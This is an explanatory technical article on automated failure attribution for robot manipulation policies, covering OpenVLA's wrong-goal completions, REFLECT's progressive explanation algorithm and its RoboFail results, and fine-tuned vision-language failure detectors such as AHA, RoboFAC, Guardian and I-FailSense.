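# Automated failure attribution for robot manipulation policies

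## What does it mean to attribute a robot's failure?

Automated failure attribution uses software to identify the cause of a robot's failure from a record of the attempt. The record is usually video, sometimes with joint positions or force readings. For manipulation robots, which grasp, move and place objects, the software typically returns a category such as "perception error" or "planning error", often with a sentence of explanation. Engineers use the result to correct the robot during a task, or to decide what to fix before the next one. For example, a robot that dropped the right cup needs a different fix from one that lifted the wrong cup. Much of the recent software relies on vision-language models (VLMs), which are networks that take images and text as input and output text.

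The wrong cup is the harder failure to explain. In *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model*, Srivastava and Aqlan (2026) ran OpenVLA, an openly available robot-control network, in a simulated kitchen. In 24 attempts, they gave it instructions that recombined parts of its training tasks. In 5 of those attempts, the robot carried out a similar training task instead. For instance, when told to put the cream cheese on the stove, it put the bowl there.

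The scene comes from LIBERO-Goal, a set of ten tasks that share one layout. *Commit While Futures Agree* (2026) lists the tasks, which include "Put the bowl on the stove" and "Put the cream cheese in the bowl", but none that puts the cream cheese on the stove. The training demonstrations therefore included picking up the cream cheese and placing something on the stove, but never both in the same demonstration.

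OpenVLA is a manipulation policy, a program or network that turns camera images, the robot's state and an instruction into movements of an arm and gripper. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, write a policy as π(A | I, ℓ, q), the probability of a short sequence of actions A given the images I, the instruction ℓ and the robot's joint state q. Most such policies use only the current inputs and keep no memory of earlier steps. A rollout is one attempt at a task, from start to finish.

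On the ten familiar instructions, OpenVLA succeeded in 78% of 352 rollouts. All 79 failures were stalls, meaning the robot completed none of the ten tasks. The bowl on the stove is a wrong-goal completion, in which the robot competently finished a task that nobody had asked for. Newer models do much better on familiar instructions. Kadam and Parsa report that a revised training recipe, OpenVLA-OFT, raised OpenVLA's average on the wider LIBERO benchmark from 76.5% to 97.1%. New combinations remained a problem, however. Li (2025), in *VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions*, tried the same cream-cheese instruction ten times each on OpenVLA-OFT and another leading model, π0, and both failed every time.

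### Three ways to build a policy

How much anyone can learn about the misplaced bowl depends on what the policy leaves behind in its logs.

In a modular pipeline, a perception module lists objects and their positions, a planner turns the list into steps, and a controller turns the steps into motion. If a robot of this kind had put the bowl on the stove, an engineer could check the object list to see whether the bowl was labeled "cream cheese". *TiPToP* (2026) describes such a system and traces all 55 failures in 173 trials to a module: 31 to grasping, 13 to errors in reconstructing the shapes of objects, 6 to the VLM that detects objects and 5 to a planner that ran out of time. When one bad output spoils the next, the engineer needs a rule for attributing the failure. *NovaPlan* (2026) attributes it to the first stage whose output the next stage cannot reliably use, so a distorted depth estimate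 that ruins later object tracking is counted as a depth estimation failure.

Even a modular system's log can miss failures. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) classifies failures as perception or planning according to which component raised an error. But the largest category is misplaced objects, at 49% of all failures, and in 93% of those cases the program finished without raising an error.

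Other policies write out a subtask before they act. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, built a single network that first generates a short text such as "pick up the plate" and then generates the movements. They split the policy in two:

π(A, s | o, ℓ) = π(A | o, s) · π(s | o, ℓ)

Here o stands for the images and joint state, ℓ for the user's prompt and s for the written subtask. The prompt affects the actions only through s. If this policy had put the bowl on the stove, s would help locate the mistake. The mistake would have happened before the subtask was written if s read "pick up the bowl", and afterwards if it read "pick up the cream cheese".

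The written reasoning is still only evidence of why a policy failed, because the images feed the movements directly and the arm can depart from what the network wrote. *Do What You Say* (2025) calls the mismatch between a written plan and the physical outcome a faithfulness gap. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, separate reasoning that improves performance from reasoning that reflects how the policy arrived at its action. They compared two versions of a driving model on 200 samples and found that further training often improved the planned path even where the written reasoning stayed the same or got worse. Although they tested driving rather than manipulation, the same concern applies to any policy that writes out its reasoning before it moves.

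OpenVLA belongs to the remaining design, the end-to-end vision-language-action model (VLA), a single network that maps images and an instruction straight to actions. (Some writers, such as Zhong, Bai and colleagues (2025) in *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models*, also include systems in which a language model writes a plan or code for a separate controller.) Kim, Pertsch and colleagues (2024), in *OpenVLA*, started from a VLM and replaced the 256 least-used entries in its vocabulary with codes for robot movement. At each step the network outputs seven numbers, each with 256 possible values, that together specify the next movement. The developers trained it on 970,000 robot demonstrations and scored it on the action codes alone. It was not trained to state a goal or a plan, and it outputs neither when it runs. The log of the cream-cheese rollout contains images, an instruction and a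 long string of seven-number actions.

### Detecting, locating, attributing, explaining

People often use "failure diagnosis" for several jobs at once. *Diagnose, Correct, and Learn from Manipulation Failures via Visual Symbols* (Zeng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) separates them, and its division works well on the cream-cheese case.

Detection means determining whether the attempt failed. Here it did, since the cream cheese is not on the stove, but the motion looks like a success, so a detector has to compare the outcome with the instruction to identify the failure. Localisation means determining when things went wrong. Zeng and colleagues have annotators mark the frame that signals the coming failure and the subtask in which it began; here that would be roughly when the gripper turned towards the bowl. Attribution means naming a cause, which may be a category (perception error), a component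 (the object detector) or a condition (poor lighting). Explanation means describing the failure in words.

It is easy to explain a robot's failure without attributing it to a cause. "The robot picked up the bowl instead of the cream cheese" is true and helpful, but it gives no cause. "The robot mistook the bowl for the cream cheese" gives a cause, so it needs further evidence. *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026) is unusually careful about this distinction, and assigns each of its 63 failures to one class based only on observable behaviour. In one task, the robot must press a button to stop a moving cube at a given pass over a target. The study records unintended contact and mistimed presses among the 23 failures, and adds that miscounting or misperception may have caused them.

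In 2020 Thielstrom and colleagues described a robot that could explain its failures in words without a language model. Its software held explicit beliefs about the world and explicit scripts for its actions. When an action failed, the software could look up the unmet condition in its own state and fill in a template such as "I could not do X because Y was not true". The template limited how detailed the explanation could be, but the explanation reported the same variables that had governed the robot's behaviour. A VLA has no such variables to look up, so its explanations have to come from an outside observer. In REFLECT (2023), that observer is a language model that reads a summary of the robot's sensor data.

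### Perception, planning and execution errors

The most common categories come from the modular pipeline. In a perception error, the robot misjudges the scene. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) includes cases where the robot does not find the target or misidentifies it. In the running case, a perception error would mean that the robot mistook the bowl for the cream cheese and did everything else correctly.

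A planning error is a wrong choice of steps. For example, the robot locates both objects, but its plan still includes the wrong step, "move the bowl". *Guardian* (2025) defines planning errors as wrong decompositions of a task into subtasks, and execution errors as subtasks that the robot does not complete. *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026) attributes 21.0% of 81 failures of a modular mobile robot to task planning. In many of these, the robot had the skill it needed, but the planner called it on the wrong target or at the wrong stage.

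An execution error occurs when the robot chooses the right step but carries it out badly. For example, the gripper reaches for the cream cheese but misses it or lets it slip. *RoboFAC* (2025) further divides execution errors into errors in motion planning and errors in controlling the movement. A typical control error is a gripper that does not close far enough.

Execution is the least plausible label for the bowl on the stove. Moving a bowl there takes an accurate grasp and an accurate placement, and a slip on the way to the cream cheese would be unlikely to produce both. The video doesn't show whether the fault was in perception or planning. A modular robot's object list would settle the question, but OpenVLA keeps no such list, and published labelling schemes classify wrong-object errors differently. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*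 (2025) uses the class "instruction adherence failures" for valid motions directed at the wrong object, relation or order. This class fits the behaviour exactly because it doesn't specify the internal cause.

### Three senses of "goal"

It is tempting to say that the robot had the wrong goal. That could mean several things.

The instructed goal is the outcome the user asks for, such as cream cheese on the stove. The executed goal is the outcome, from a list, that the robot's behaviour brings about, such as the bowl on the stove. Srivastava and Aqlan use a simulator to check ten conditions at every step, one for each task. The executed goal is the task whose condition first holds for five steps or until the rollout ends. Because cream cheese on the stove is not one of the ten conditions, a robot that put it there would register as a stall.

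The represented goal is a state inside the policy that represents an outcome and causes the behaviour leading to it. Nobody can identify this goal from the video alone, and the cream-cheese case is compatible with at least three accounts of it.

Perhaps the network converted an unfamiliar instruction into the nearest familiar one, so that its internal state represented "bowl on the stove" and the arm moved accordingly.

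Alternatively, the network may have registered the cream cheese, but a habit tied to the scene overrode it. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *When Vision Overrides Language* that OpenVLA-OFT still completed 69.1% of LIBERO tasks with the instruction removed, because the look of the scene was enough to trigger the usual behaviour. In LIBERO-Goal, where the scene is the same for every task, the figure fell to 10.0%. Habit alone is therefore a weak explanation for the choice of the bowl. The word "stove" would also have had to narrow the choice to the one training task that ends with an object on the stove.

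A third possibility is that the network represents places where we would expect objects. When Li moved target objects to new positions, all four models tested failed because the arm went to the old position and took whatever was there. Li concludes that "cream cheese" means something like "the thing at the spot where the cream cheese used to be". This account does not explain the bowl by itself, since it predicts a reach towards the cream cheese's usual spot, but on this account a represented goal could be a place rather than an object. Li also blended π0's internal text states for two training tasks, shifting gradually from one to the other during the rollout. π0 then put the cream cheese on the stove in all ten runs. It seems to have represented both halves of the task without joining them, which looks more like a store of separate reaches than a single intended outcome. It is uncertain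 whether OpenVLA works the same way, because Li ran this experiment on π0.

Different explanations of a failure call for different repairs. If the policy misread the instruction, more varied language in training may help. If a habit overrode the instruction, the instruction may need more influence on the action. If the policy relies on where objects usually are, moving them around between demonstrations may help.

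### Reading a network and scoring the result

Researchers usually start looking for a represented goal with a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a piece of information from a network's internal activations. Srivastava and Aqlan recorded OpenVLA's activations during ordinary rollouts, labelled every step with the task that the robot eventually completed, and fitted a probe to predict the label. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it to act.

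Papers in this literature often report AUROC, also written AUC, which is the probability that a detector gives a higher score to a random positive case than to a random negative one. Chance is 0.5. Srivastava and Aqlan changed the instruction in the middle of a rollout and used a probe to distinguish rollouts that ignored the change from rollouts that followed it. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.88 in comparisons within the same pair of tasks.

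Balanced accuracy is the average of a classifier's accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures, and chance is again 0.5. It keeps a classifier from scoring well just by always predicting the more common outcome. The dataset Zeng and colleagues assembled has 4,545 failed attempts and 657 successful ones, so a classifier that labeled every attempt a failure would be right 87% of the time but have a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

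## How does REFLECT explain a failure?

*REFLECT* (Liu, Bahety and Song, 2023) explains a failure by converting the robot's camera images, sound and gripper state into text, then asking a language model, GPT-4, questions about that text. Earlier explainers each covered a narrow range of failures, such as failed picks or failed searches for an object. Because GPT-4 already had general knowledge of kitchens, a single system could handle a dropped pot, a closed fridge or a plan with a missing step. But GPT-4 could only reason about what the text included, so much of REFLECT's design concerns what to include.

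### From sensor data to text

REFLECT summarises an attempt at three levels of detail. The first covers every frame. An object detector labels the objects in each colour image, and the camera's depth readings place the labelled pixels in three dimensions, producing a cloud of labelled points. When an object's state matters to the task, CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a phrase, picks the best-matching description from a fixed list. On the real robot, a pot can be "filled with water" or "empty", and a faucet can be "toggled on" or "toggled off".

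Fixed geometric rules then work out how the objects are arranged. There are eight possible relations: inside, on top of, left, right, above, below, occluding and near. Two of them require contact, which the software assumes when the closest points of two objects are less than 5 cm apart:

- Object A is *inside* B if more than 50% of A's points fall within B's convex hull, the tightest shape without dents that encloses B's points.
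- Object A is *on top of* B if more than 70% of A's points lie over B's footprint and more than 70% are higher than the top of B's bounding box.

For objects between 5 and 40 cm apart, the software uses direction. It takes an arrow of length one pointing from B's centre to A's. If the arrow's rightward component is over 0.8, which means A lies within about 37 degrees of directly rightward, the software labels A as being on the right of B.

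The objects, states and relations form a scene graph, a network in which each node is an object and each link is a relation. The robot has its own node and a special link to whatever is in its gripper. To keep the graph small, the software includes only objects named in the plan and objects spatially related to them. In the cream-cheese case, the plan would include the cream cheese and the stove, and the software would add the bowl to the graph once it came close enough to either of them.

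A camera rarely captures the whole scene, so REFLECT carries points over from earlier frames. When an object moves, its new position replaces the old one. REFLECT removes an object from the graph if it disappears while the robot is handling it, because its location is unknown.

Sound goes through a similar matching process. The software cuts out the quiet stretches of the recording and compares each remaining clip s with a list L of candidate labels, such as "something drops". It picks the label

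l* = argmax over l in L of f₁(s) · f₂(l) / (‖f₁(s)‖ ‖f₂(l)‖)

where f₁ turns a clip into a list of numbers and f₂ does the same for a label. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, so it is highest when they point the same way. This rule always returns a label. If a sound isn't on the list, it gets the name of the closest one that is.

Most frames look almost the same as the one before. The second level therefore keeps only key frames, which meet at least one of three conditions:

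1. The scene graph differs from the previous frame's.
2. The robot has just finished an action.
3. A sound starts or ends.

A template turns each key frame into a caption with the time, the robot's current action, the visible objects and their states, the relations between them, and any sound.

The third level is even shorter, keeping only the observation at the end of each subgoal, a step of the plan such as "put pot in sink". Liu and colleagues found it hard to say what every small movement should achieve, but a language model can check the outcome of a subgoal.

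### The progressive algorithm

The algorithm is "progressive" because it starts with the shortest summary and turns to the longer one only after finding a problem.

```
for each subgoal g in the plan, in order:
    ask: does the observation at the end of g satisfy g?
    if the answer is No:
        t = the time of that observation
        ask: given all captions up to t,
             what happened at t, and what caused it?
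        return the explanation and its time steps    # execution analysis

if every answer was Yes and the task still failed:
    ask: given the plan, the goal state and the final scene,
         what is wrong with the plan?
    ask: which time step matters most?
    return the explanation and the time step         # planning analysis
```

REFLECT gives GPT-4 different evidence in each branch. For execution analysis, it provides the history but not the goal state. For planning analysis, it provides the goal state, the plan and the final scene, but not the history. It also tells GPT-4 in the planning prompt that the robot carried out every action in the plan successfully.

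The yes-or-no checks determine the type of failure before GPT-4 explains it. If a check fails, REFLECT classifies the case as an execution failure. If all the checks pass but the task still failed, REFLECT classifies it as a planning failure. A single wrong answer can put a case in the wrong category, and the prompt may then lack the evidence GPT-4 needs. REFLECT also has no category for perception errors. If a robot mistakes a spoon for a knife, the check on "pick up knife" should fail, and REFLECT then analyzes the case as an execution failure, just as it would a slip or a drop.

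### Boiling water, twice

Liu and colleagues work through a simulated task in which the robot has to fill a pot with water and put it on a lit burner. In this attempt, it drops the pot on the way to the stove.

| Time | Action | Main content of the caption | Subgoal met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00:18 | Pick up pot | Empty pot in gripper | Yes |
| 00:25 | Put pot in sink | Pot in sink, gripper empty | Yes |
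| 00:28 | Turn on faucet | Pot full, sound of running water | Yes |
| 00:31 | Turn off faucet | Pot full, faucet off | Yes |
| 00:34 | Pick up pot | Full pot in gripper | Yes |
| 00:36 | Move to fourth burner | Gripper empty, sound of something dropping | Not checked |
| 00:44 | Put pot on fourth burner | All burners off, gripper empty | No |

The drop happens at 00:36, but moving to the stove is not a subgoal, so REFLECT runs no check until 00:44. The observation then lists four burners, all off, and an empty gripper. The check returns No, and the algorithm enters execution analysis.

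GPT-4 now receives the captions from the beginning. The caption at 00:36 records that the gripper is empty, something has dropped, and the pot is back on a countertop with no water in it. GPT-4 outputs the explanation that the robot tried to place a pot it was no longer holding, and it traces this symptom, which the algorithm found at 00:44, to the drop at 00:36. The captions contain nothing about why the pot fell. A weak grip, a bad grasp point and a collision would all have produced much the same text.

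In another attempt at the task, the robot keeps hold of the pot. It puts the pot on a burner at 00:46 and turns on a burner at 00:49. Every check passes, but in the final scene the pot is on the fourth burner and the second burner is turned on. GPT-4 identifies the mismatch and gives 00:49 as the relevant time.

REFLECT counts this as a planning failure, but the plan in the prompt is fine as written. It has the robot put the pot on "stove burner" and then toggle on "stove burner", without numbering the burners. The mistake was in which burner the last step referred to, and an engineer might reasonably look for it in whatever part of the system matches the word "burner" to a particular object.

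REFLECT also uses its explanation to correct the failure. It prompts GPT-4 again with the explanation, the original plan, the final scene and the goal state, and asks for a correction. In this example, GPT-4 proposed turning off the second burner and turning on the fourth. REFLECT then matches each proposed step to the closest action the robot can perform.

### RoboFail and the results

To test the system, Liu and colleagues assembled RoboFail, a set of 130 failed attempts. One hundred come from AI2-THOR, a household simulator, where the researchers introduced ten failures by hand for each of ten tasks. The other 30 come from a UR5e robot arm performing 11 tasks in a toy kitchen.

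Human judges, in two groups of three, compared each explanation from REFLECT with the one in the dataset and marked it correct, incorrect or unsure. The majority decided. The table below shows how many explanations they accepted. The case counts were calculated from the reported percentages and the totals of 100 and 30.

| Version tested | Execution failures | Planning failures |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, full system | 88.4% (38 of 43) | 84.2% (48 of 57) |
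| Real robot, full system | 68.8% (11 of 16) | 78.6% (11 of 14) |
| Real robot, without sound | 50.0% (8 of 16) | 78.6% (11 of 14) |
| Real robot, without the progressive algorithm | 43.8% (7 of 16) | 71.4% (10 of 14) |

The real-robot figures are based on very few cases. The 95% confidence interval is about 44% to 86% for 11 out of 16, and about 52% to 92% for 11 out of 14. So although the percentages differ by ten points, there is no good evidence that REFLECT explains real planning failures better than real execution failures.

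Without sound, REFLECT explained three fewer failures, all of them execution failures. Three is a small number, but the pattern makes sense because sound helps when an object falls out of view or a pot hides the burner underneath it, and neither has much to do with whether the plan was correct.

The evidence for the progressive algorithm is stronger because it includes more cases. Without the algorithm, GPT-4 received the summary and a direct request to explain the failure. It then got four fewer execution failures and one fewer planning failure right on the real robot. In simulation, its accuracy on planning failures fell from 48 of 57 to 35. In one case, which involved frying an egg, GPT-4 answered the direct request by saying that the robot had no egg to put in the pan, which was true but only described the symptom. When it used the algorithm's subgoal checks, it traced the problem back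 to "pick up egg" and found that the fridge was closed.

Liu and colleagues also tried two other ways of producing the text. When BLIP-2, an image-captioning network, described the frames, only 1 of the 16 real execution failures got an acceptable explanation, because ordinary captions leave out the states and positions that matter. When a language model replaced the fixed rules for condensing the frame-by-frame record, 6 of the 16 failures got an acceptable explanation. In the egg case, the model's summary mentioned the empty gripper but left out the closed fridge.

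REFLECT was better at finding when a failure happened than at explaining it. On the real robot, it identified the right time range for 15 of the 16 execution failures and correctly explained 11. Its time ranges would have been useful to an engineer who only wanted to know which part of the video to watch.

A second test of the explanations, which doesn't depend on judges' interpretations, is whether they help correct the robot's plan. In simulation, the corrected plan completed the task in 34 of 43 execution failures and 46 of 57 planning failures. Without the explanation in the correction prompt, those numbers fell to 18 and 32. In one case, a cup was blocking the coffee machine. GPT-4 planned to move the cup first when given the explanation, but repeated the original plan without it. However, a correction can succeed even if the explanation doesn't identify the underlying cause. For example,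 picking up a dropped pot and trying again may work regardless of why it slipped.

RoboFail is an incomplete test of attribution. It contains only failed attempts, so it cannot show how often REFLECT would find a fault in a successful one. Liu and colleagues also scored REFLECT's explanations, failure times and corrections, but not whether its algorithm chose the right branch. Later work has still used the dataset and its categories. *AHA* (2024) based its list of seven failure modes partly on REFLECT, and *Guardian* uses RoboFail to test its model on failures not seen in training.

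### What the system has to know beforehand

REFLECT starts with a lot of information that a recording of OpenVLA would not contain. The plan is the most important, because every subgoal check compares the scene with a step that a person or planner wrote in advance. Planning analysis also needs a description of the goal state, such as a full pot on a burner that is on, and the information that the task failed.

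Since OpenVLA produces no plan, an engineer could give REFLECT the instruction as a one-step plan, "put the cream cheese on the stove". If the robot put the bowl on the stove instead, the check should fail and the algorithm would begin execution analysis. GPT-4 might well correctly report that the robot moved the wrong object. But the case would count as an execution failure, the least plausible label for it, because planning analysis begins only when every check has passed. The engineer could write a more detailed plan, but there would be no reason to think that the network had followed it.

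The simulated results also depend on perfect perception, because in AI2-THOR REFLECT took the identity and state of every object directly from the simulator. The 88.4% and 84.2% therefore measure how well the rules and GPT-4 work when the objects and states in the text are right. On the real robot, REFLECT had to use an object detector, CLIP and a sound classifier, and Liu and colleagues blame perception errors for the lower scores there. That is plausible, but the real tasks and failures also differed from the simulated ones.

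REFLECT did not diagnose a learned policy in any of these tests. In the real kitchen, a person steered the arm by remote control. Liu and colleagues show several of the resulting explanations on their project page. One closely resembles the cream-cheese case: the task was to boil water, and REFLECT reported that the robot had put a bowl on the burner instead of the pot. In other examples, the robot picked up a spoon instead of a knife, or a pink cup instead of the blue one that held the coffee.

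REFLECT doesn't explain why the robot chose the bowl. That hardly matters in this dataset, since the operator presumably put the bowl there to create a failure, but it would be the main question with OpenVLA. A list of possible extensions to the code, copied on Ecosyste.ms' *REFLECT* page, includes connecting the framework to an existing policy.

The later *WorldFailBench* (2026) is more explicit about what these labels mean. It adapts the split between planning and execution failures from REFLECT and Guardian, but defines both by observable behaviour and states that they do not establish causes inside the policy. It counts choosing the wrong target as a planning failure, so the bowl on the stove would be a planning failure there but an execution failure under REFLECT's algorithm. Unlike that algorithm, annotators can also label a failure indeterminate, for example when something blocks the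 camera's view at the decisive moment.

### Low-level failures and a later narrator

Liu and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Their geometric rules may not be enough for more complex scenes, and somebody has to list each object's possible states in advance. The system also assumes that only the robot moves objects during the task, so a person who took the pot away could confuse it.

REFLECT's most important limit for manipulation is that it is weaker on low-level control failures. Its text describes objects, states and positions, but not forces or the gripper's exact path. WorldFailBench gives the example of a gripper that closes beside a mug's handle and rises without the mug. In REFLECT's captions, this would appear as a pick-up action followed by an empty gripper. A grasp in the right place with too little force would appear the same way, although the first failure calls for better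 positioning and the second for a tighter grip.

One response is to show the model more of the original images. *KITE* (2026) gives a VLM selected frames along with a rough 3D scene graph and a description of the robot. It keeps the graph because it is often unclear from a flat image which of two objects is in front.

Another approach is to put the robot's own readings into words. *I Can Tell What I Am Doing* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2024) introduced RONAR, which narrates a robot's activity as it happens. Like REFLECT, it describes the scene and keeps track of the plan. It adds a summary of the joints, such as that the arm is mostly retracted and hardly moving, and a history of how earlier subgoals turned out. The user can ask for brief alerts, a plain account or a detailed log with numbers.

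RONAR saves a key frame when the running total of unusually large changes in the image and the robot's joints passes a threshold, and whenever the robot starts a new stage of its plan. At the threshold the researchers adopted, this reduced an average of 1,018 frames per attempt to about 30. The selected frames included one within 1.5 seconds of the failure in 62% of cases.

In tests on 70 attempts at four household tasks with a Stretch, a mobile robot with one arm, RONAR scored about 11% higher than REFLECT at explaining failures and about the same at finding when they happened. The comparison was somewhat unfair to REFLECT, which had to run without sound because the robot had no microphone. A vision-only version of RONAR did 19% worse on explanations than the full system, which suggests that the joint readings and the plan helped a good deal. The plan was reliable in these tests because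 the Stretch followed a scripted sequence of stages, and RONAR could read the current stage from the robot's software.

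## How are vision-language models trained to name causes?

REFLECT uses GPT-4 with no further training on robot data. Several later systems instead fine-tune a VLM, which means they continue training a finished model on a smaller, specialised set of examples. Examples of failures are hard to find because robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations. Running a policy until it fails is slow and sometimes unsafe, and somebody then has to watch each video and work out what went wrong.

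So researchers manufacture the failures. The recipe has four steps:

1. Take a demonstration in which the robot succeeds.
2. Introduce a known fault.
3. Record the fault as the correct answer.
4. Fine-tune a VLM to give that answer when it receives the images.

Labeling the cause of failure takes almost no work, because whoever spoiled the demonstration already knows how they did it. The label's meaning depends on what they changed. In a simulator, they can change the robot's movement. With a recorded video of a real robot, they usually keep the movement and change the sentence paired with the video.

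### Breaking a simulated demonstration

*AHA*, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, introduced FailGen, a program that generates failed demonstrations automatically. FailGen works on RLBench, a simulator in which each task comes with a scripted demonstration. The script is a series of keyframes, which are gripper poses the arm has to reach in order. FailGen changes one keyframe so that the demonstration fails at a known point.

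The developers chose seven failure modes to introduce after looking through two large robot datasets and the rollouts of policies trained by imitation.

| Failure mode | What FailGen changes |
|---|---|
| Incomplete grasp | Leaves out the command that closes the gripper |
| Slip | Releases the gripper shortly after it closes |
| Misaligned keyframe | Shifts the target position along one axis |
| Incorrect rotation | Turns the gripper to the wrong angle |
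| Missing rotation | Prevents a turn that the task needs |
| Wrong action sequence | Reorders the keyframes, so that a cube arrives at a drawer before the drawer is open |
| Wrong target object | Applies the keyframes for one object to another |

Some of these changes are harmless at some points in a task, so FailGen tries every failure mode at every keyframe and uses the simulator's success test to find the combinations that make the task fail. The text comes from templates, with a question that describes the current sub-task and asks whether it succeeded and, if not, why. A typical answer is that the gripper rotated with an incorrect roll angle. FailGen produced about 49,000 image-text pairs across 79 simulated tasks.

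For the scripted arm, these labels name real causes, because the same script completes the task without the change. Labels for real failures are rarely this well supported. However, every cause in the dataset is a change to a gripper command, because a script has no earlier stage that could go wrong.

For example, FailGen's wrong-object mode moves the keyframes meant for a red cup to a green cup, keeping the gripper in the same position relative to the object. The arm then picks up the green cup. The script uses no vision or language, so the error can't come from confusing two colours or misunderstanding the word "red". A VLM trained on the result learns to answer "wrong target object" when a robot told to fetch the red cup takes the green one. That answer correctly describes the failure, whatever led the robot to the green cup.

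*RoboFAC* puts the same idea in a more general form. It describes each stage of a task by five values: the gripper's position p, its orientation q, how far it closes G, the object it handles b and the time t. A fault is a departure from the correct value, written here with a prime:

- position: p′ = p + δp
- orientation: q′ = δq ⊗ q, where ⊗ applies an extra rotation
- grasp: G′ < G
- object: b′ ≠ b
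- timing: t′ = t ± δt

The sixth fault is skipping a stage. Timing faults, which RoboFAC adds to AHA's list, matter because some of RoboFAC's tasks take place on a spinning disc, where an otherwise good grasp misses the object if it comes at the wrong moment.

RoboFAC creates failures in simulation by replacing the expert's program with code that goes wrong at a chosen stage. It discards runs in which the arm hits something unexpectedly or moves in jumps, since these would contain a second, unrecorded fault. The dataset has 8,960 simulated failures and 480 real ones that people recorded while steering an arm by remote control. Its 78,623 question-and-answer pairs cover the task, its stages, whether the task failed, the stage, type and cause of the failure, and how the robot should recover.

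RoboFAC classifies acting on the wrong object as a task planning error, and attributes such errors to poor task decomposition or to a VLA's failure to connect words to objects. That explanation may well be right for VLAs, but in the simulated training data, the object was chosen by code.

Whether a motion fails, and how, also depends on the scene. *FailureGen* (2026), which is unrelated to FailGen, takes the motion from a recorded failure and uses a world model (a network that generates video of what a given movement would lead to) to show the same motion in a new scene. The result may be a different failure, or even a success. For example, a shift of a few centimetres that misses a narrow handle might still land on a wide bowl, so the new video cannot simply keep the original label.

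### What the model receives

AHA's input is a single image with many frames arranged in a grid. Each row shows one camera's view and each column shows one keyframe, in chronological order, with white patches where a keyframe is missing. Several cameras help when the arm blocks one view, and the columns let the model compare the scene before and after a movement.

An image encoder turns the grid into numbers, a two-layer network called a projector converts these into the format the language model uses for words, and the language model, LLaMA-2-13B, writes the answer. Fine-tuning changes the projector and the language model but not the image encoder, so AHA learns to describe failures using visual features its encoder could already extract. To preserve the model's general abilities, *AHA* mixes the 49,000 failure pairs, about 6% of the total, with 665,000 conversations about ordinary images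 and 100,000 examples of locating objects.

Packing many frames into one picture loses detail. *Guardian* (first released in December 2025 and since revised) instead passes each image through the encoder separately. In a comparison using several cameras, this raised the model's accuracy at judging actions from 0.74 to 0.83. Its accuracy at judging plans rose only from 0.82 to 0.84, probably because a plan comes with a single image of the starting scene.

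### Checking plans and checking actions

Guardian divides its job into two checks:

VLM_plan(I_start, T, P) → 0 or 1

VLM_exec(I_start, I_end, T, P_i) → 0 or 1

Before the robot moves, the planning check gives the model an image of the scene, the instruction T and the whole plan P, and the model classifies the plan as correct or incorrect. The execution check gives the model images from before and after one subtask P_i of the plan, but none from during it, along with the instruction and the subtask's description. The model then predicts whether the robot completed the subtask.

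Each check needs its own manufactured failures. For the planning check, a language model rewrites one element of a correct plan, such as the object or its destination. In the running case, "pick up the cream cheese" might become "pick up the bowl". Simple rules create the other planning faults by swapping or deleting steps or inserting contradictory ones. For the execution check, the researchers interfere with one subtask in RLBench so that the gripper stays open, misses its target, handles the wrong object or leaves the right one in the wrong place. With real data added, the full set has more than 36,000 examples, split evenly between successes and failures.

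Guardian compares these failures with natural ones from a robot policy, 3D-LOTUS++, using three hand-labelled failures from each of 92 simulated tasks, and finds a similar mix of failure types. That is better evidence of realism than most such datasets offer, but 3D-LOTUS++ has a separate language-model planner, so the comparison doesn't show that the same categories fit a network like OpenVLA, which has none.

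Guardian also writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. A larger VLM, InternVL3-38B, generates the training examples for this reasoning. It receives the images, the objects' names and positions, the robot's state and the reason for the failure, then writes the steps that lead to the conclusion it was given. These traces average 118 tokens. For an action, they describe the image from before, then the image from after, and then assess the difference.

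Training on the traces raised the average accuracy of the verdicts from 0.80 to 0.83 for actions and from 0.78 to 0.84 for plans, but writing the trace increased the time per example from 0.68 to 4.3 seconds. A version that learned from traces but answered without writing one reached 0.81 for actions and 0.83 for plans at the original speed.

A person also examined 300 of Guardian's traces, and in every case the verdict matched the trace's conclusion. The study calls this property faithfulness, but a faithful trace can still be wrong about the robot. When Guardian's verdict was wrong, the first mistake was usually that Guardian, rather than the robot, had misperceived the images. The study calls these perception errors, and they accounted for between 68% and 93% of errors depending on the benchmark.

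### Keeping the video and changing the sentence

A robot's actions can't be changed after they are recorded, and Guardian considers current image-editing models too unreliable about physics to fake a failure. For its real-robot examples, which come from the BridgeData V2 dataset, it keeps the recording and changes the instruction. A language model or a simple rule, such as swapping one preposition for another, alters the instruction so that the recorded action no longer satisfies it. Guardian also creates failures by keeping the instruction and replacing the final image with the first one, so that the robot appears to have achieved nothing.

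Swapping the first and last images of an "open drawer" demonstration gives a plausible example of "close drawer", and these reversals added about 20% to the successful demonstrations.

In *I-FailSense*, Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) built entire datasets by changing the instruction. They studied semantic misalignment, in which a robot does something meaningful that isn't what the instruction asked for, as in the example of the bowl on the stove. They contrast it with control errors, such as dropping an object, which a viewer can often spot without knowing the instruction. By their count, six of AHA's seven failure modes are control errors, and the seventh, choosing the wrong target object, is a semantic misalignment.

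Their method starts with a demonstration τ and the instruction g* that it fulfils. They pair τ with an instruction g and assign a label y:

y = 1 if g = g*, and y = 0 otherwise

Half the pairs keep the original instruction, and the other half get a different one from the same category of task. For instance, a video of an arm turning a pink cube to the right appears with an instruction to turn it to the left. If the false instruction were to open a drawer, a model could reject it just by noticing that no drawer moved. The main dataset uses 34 simulated tasks in six categories, with 11 different wordings for each task. A second dataset applies the method to real recordings.

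I-FailSense trains on these pairs in two stages. It first fine-tunes a VLM with 3 billion parameters to output either success or failure. It then freezes the VLM and attaches three small classifiers to different layers of its language model. The final verdict is a vote in which the VLM's own answer counts double, so the three classifiers can overrule it only when they all agree. I-FailSense detects failures but does not attribute them, because it outputs no category or explanation.

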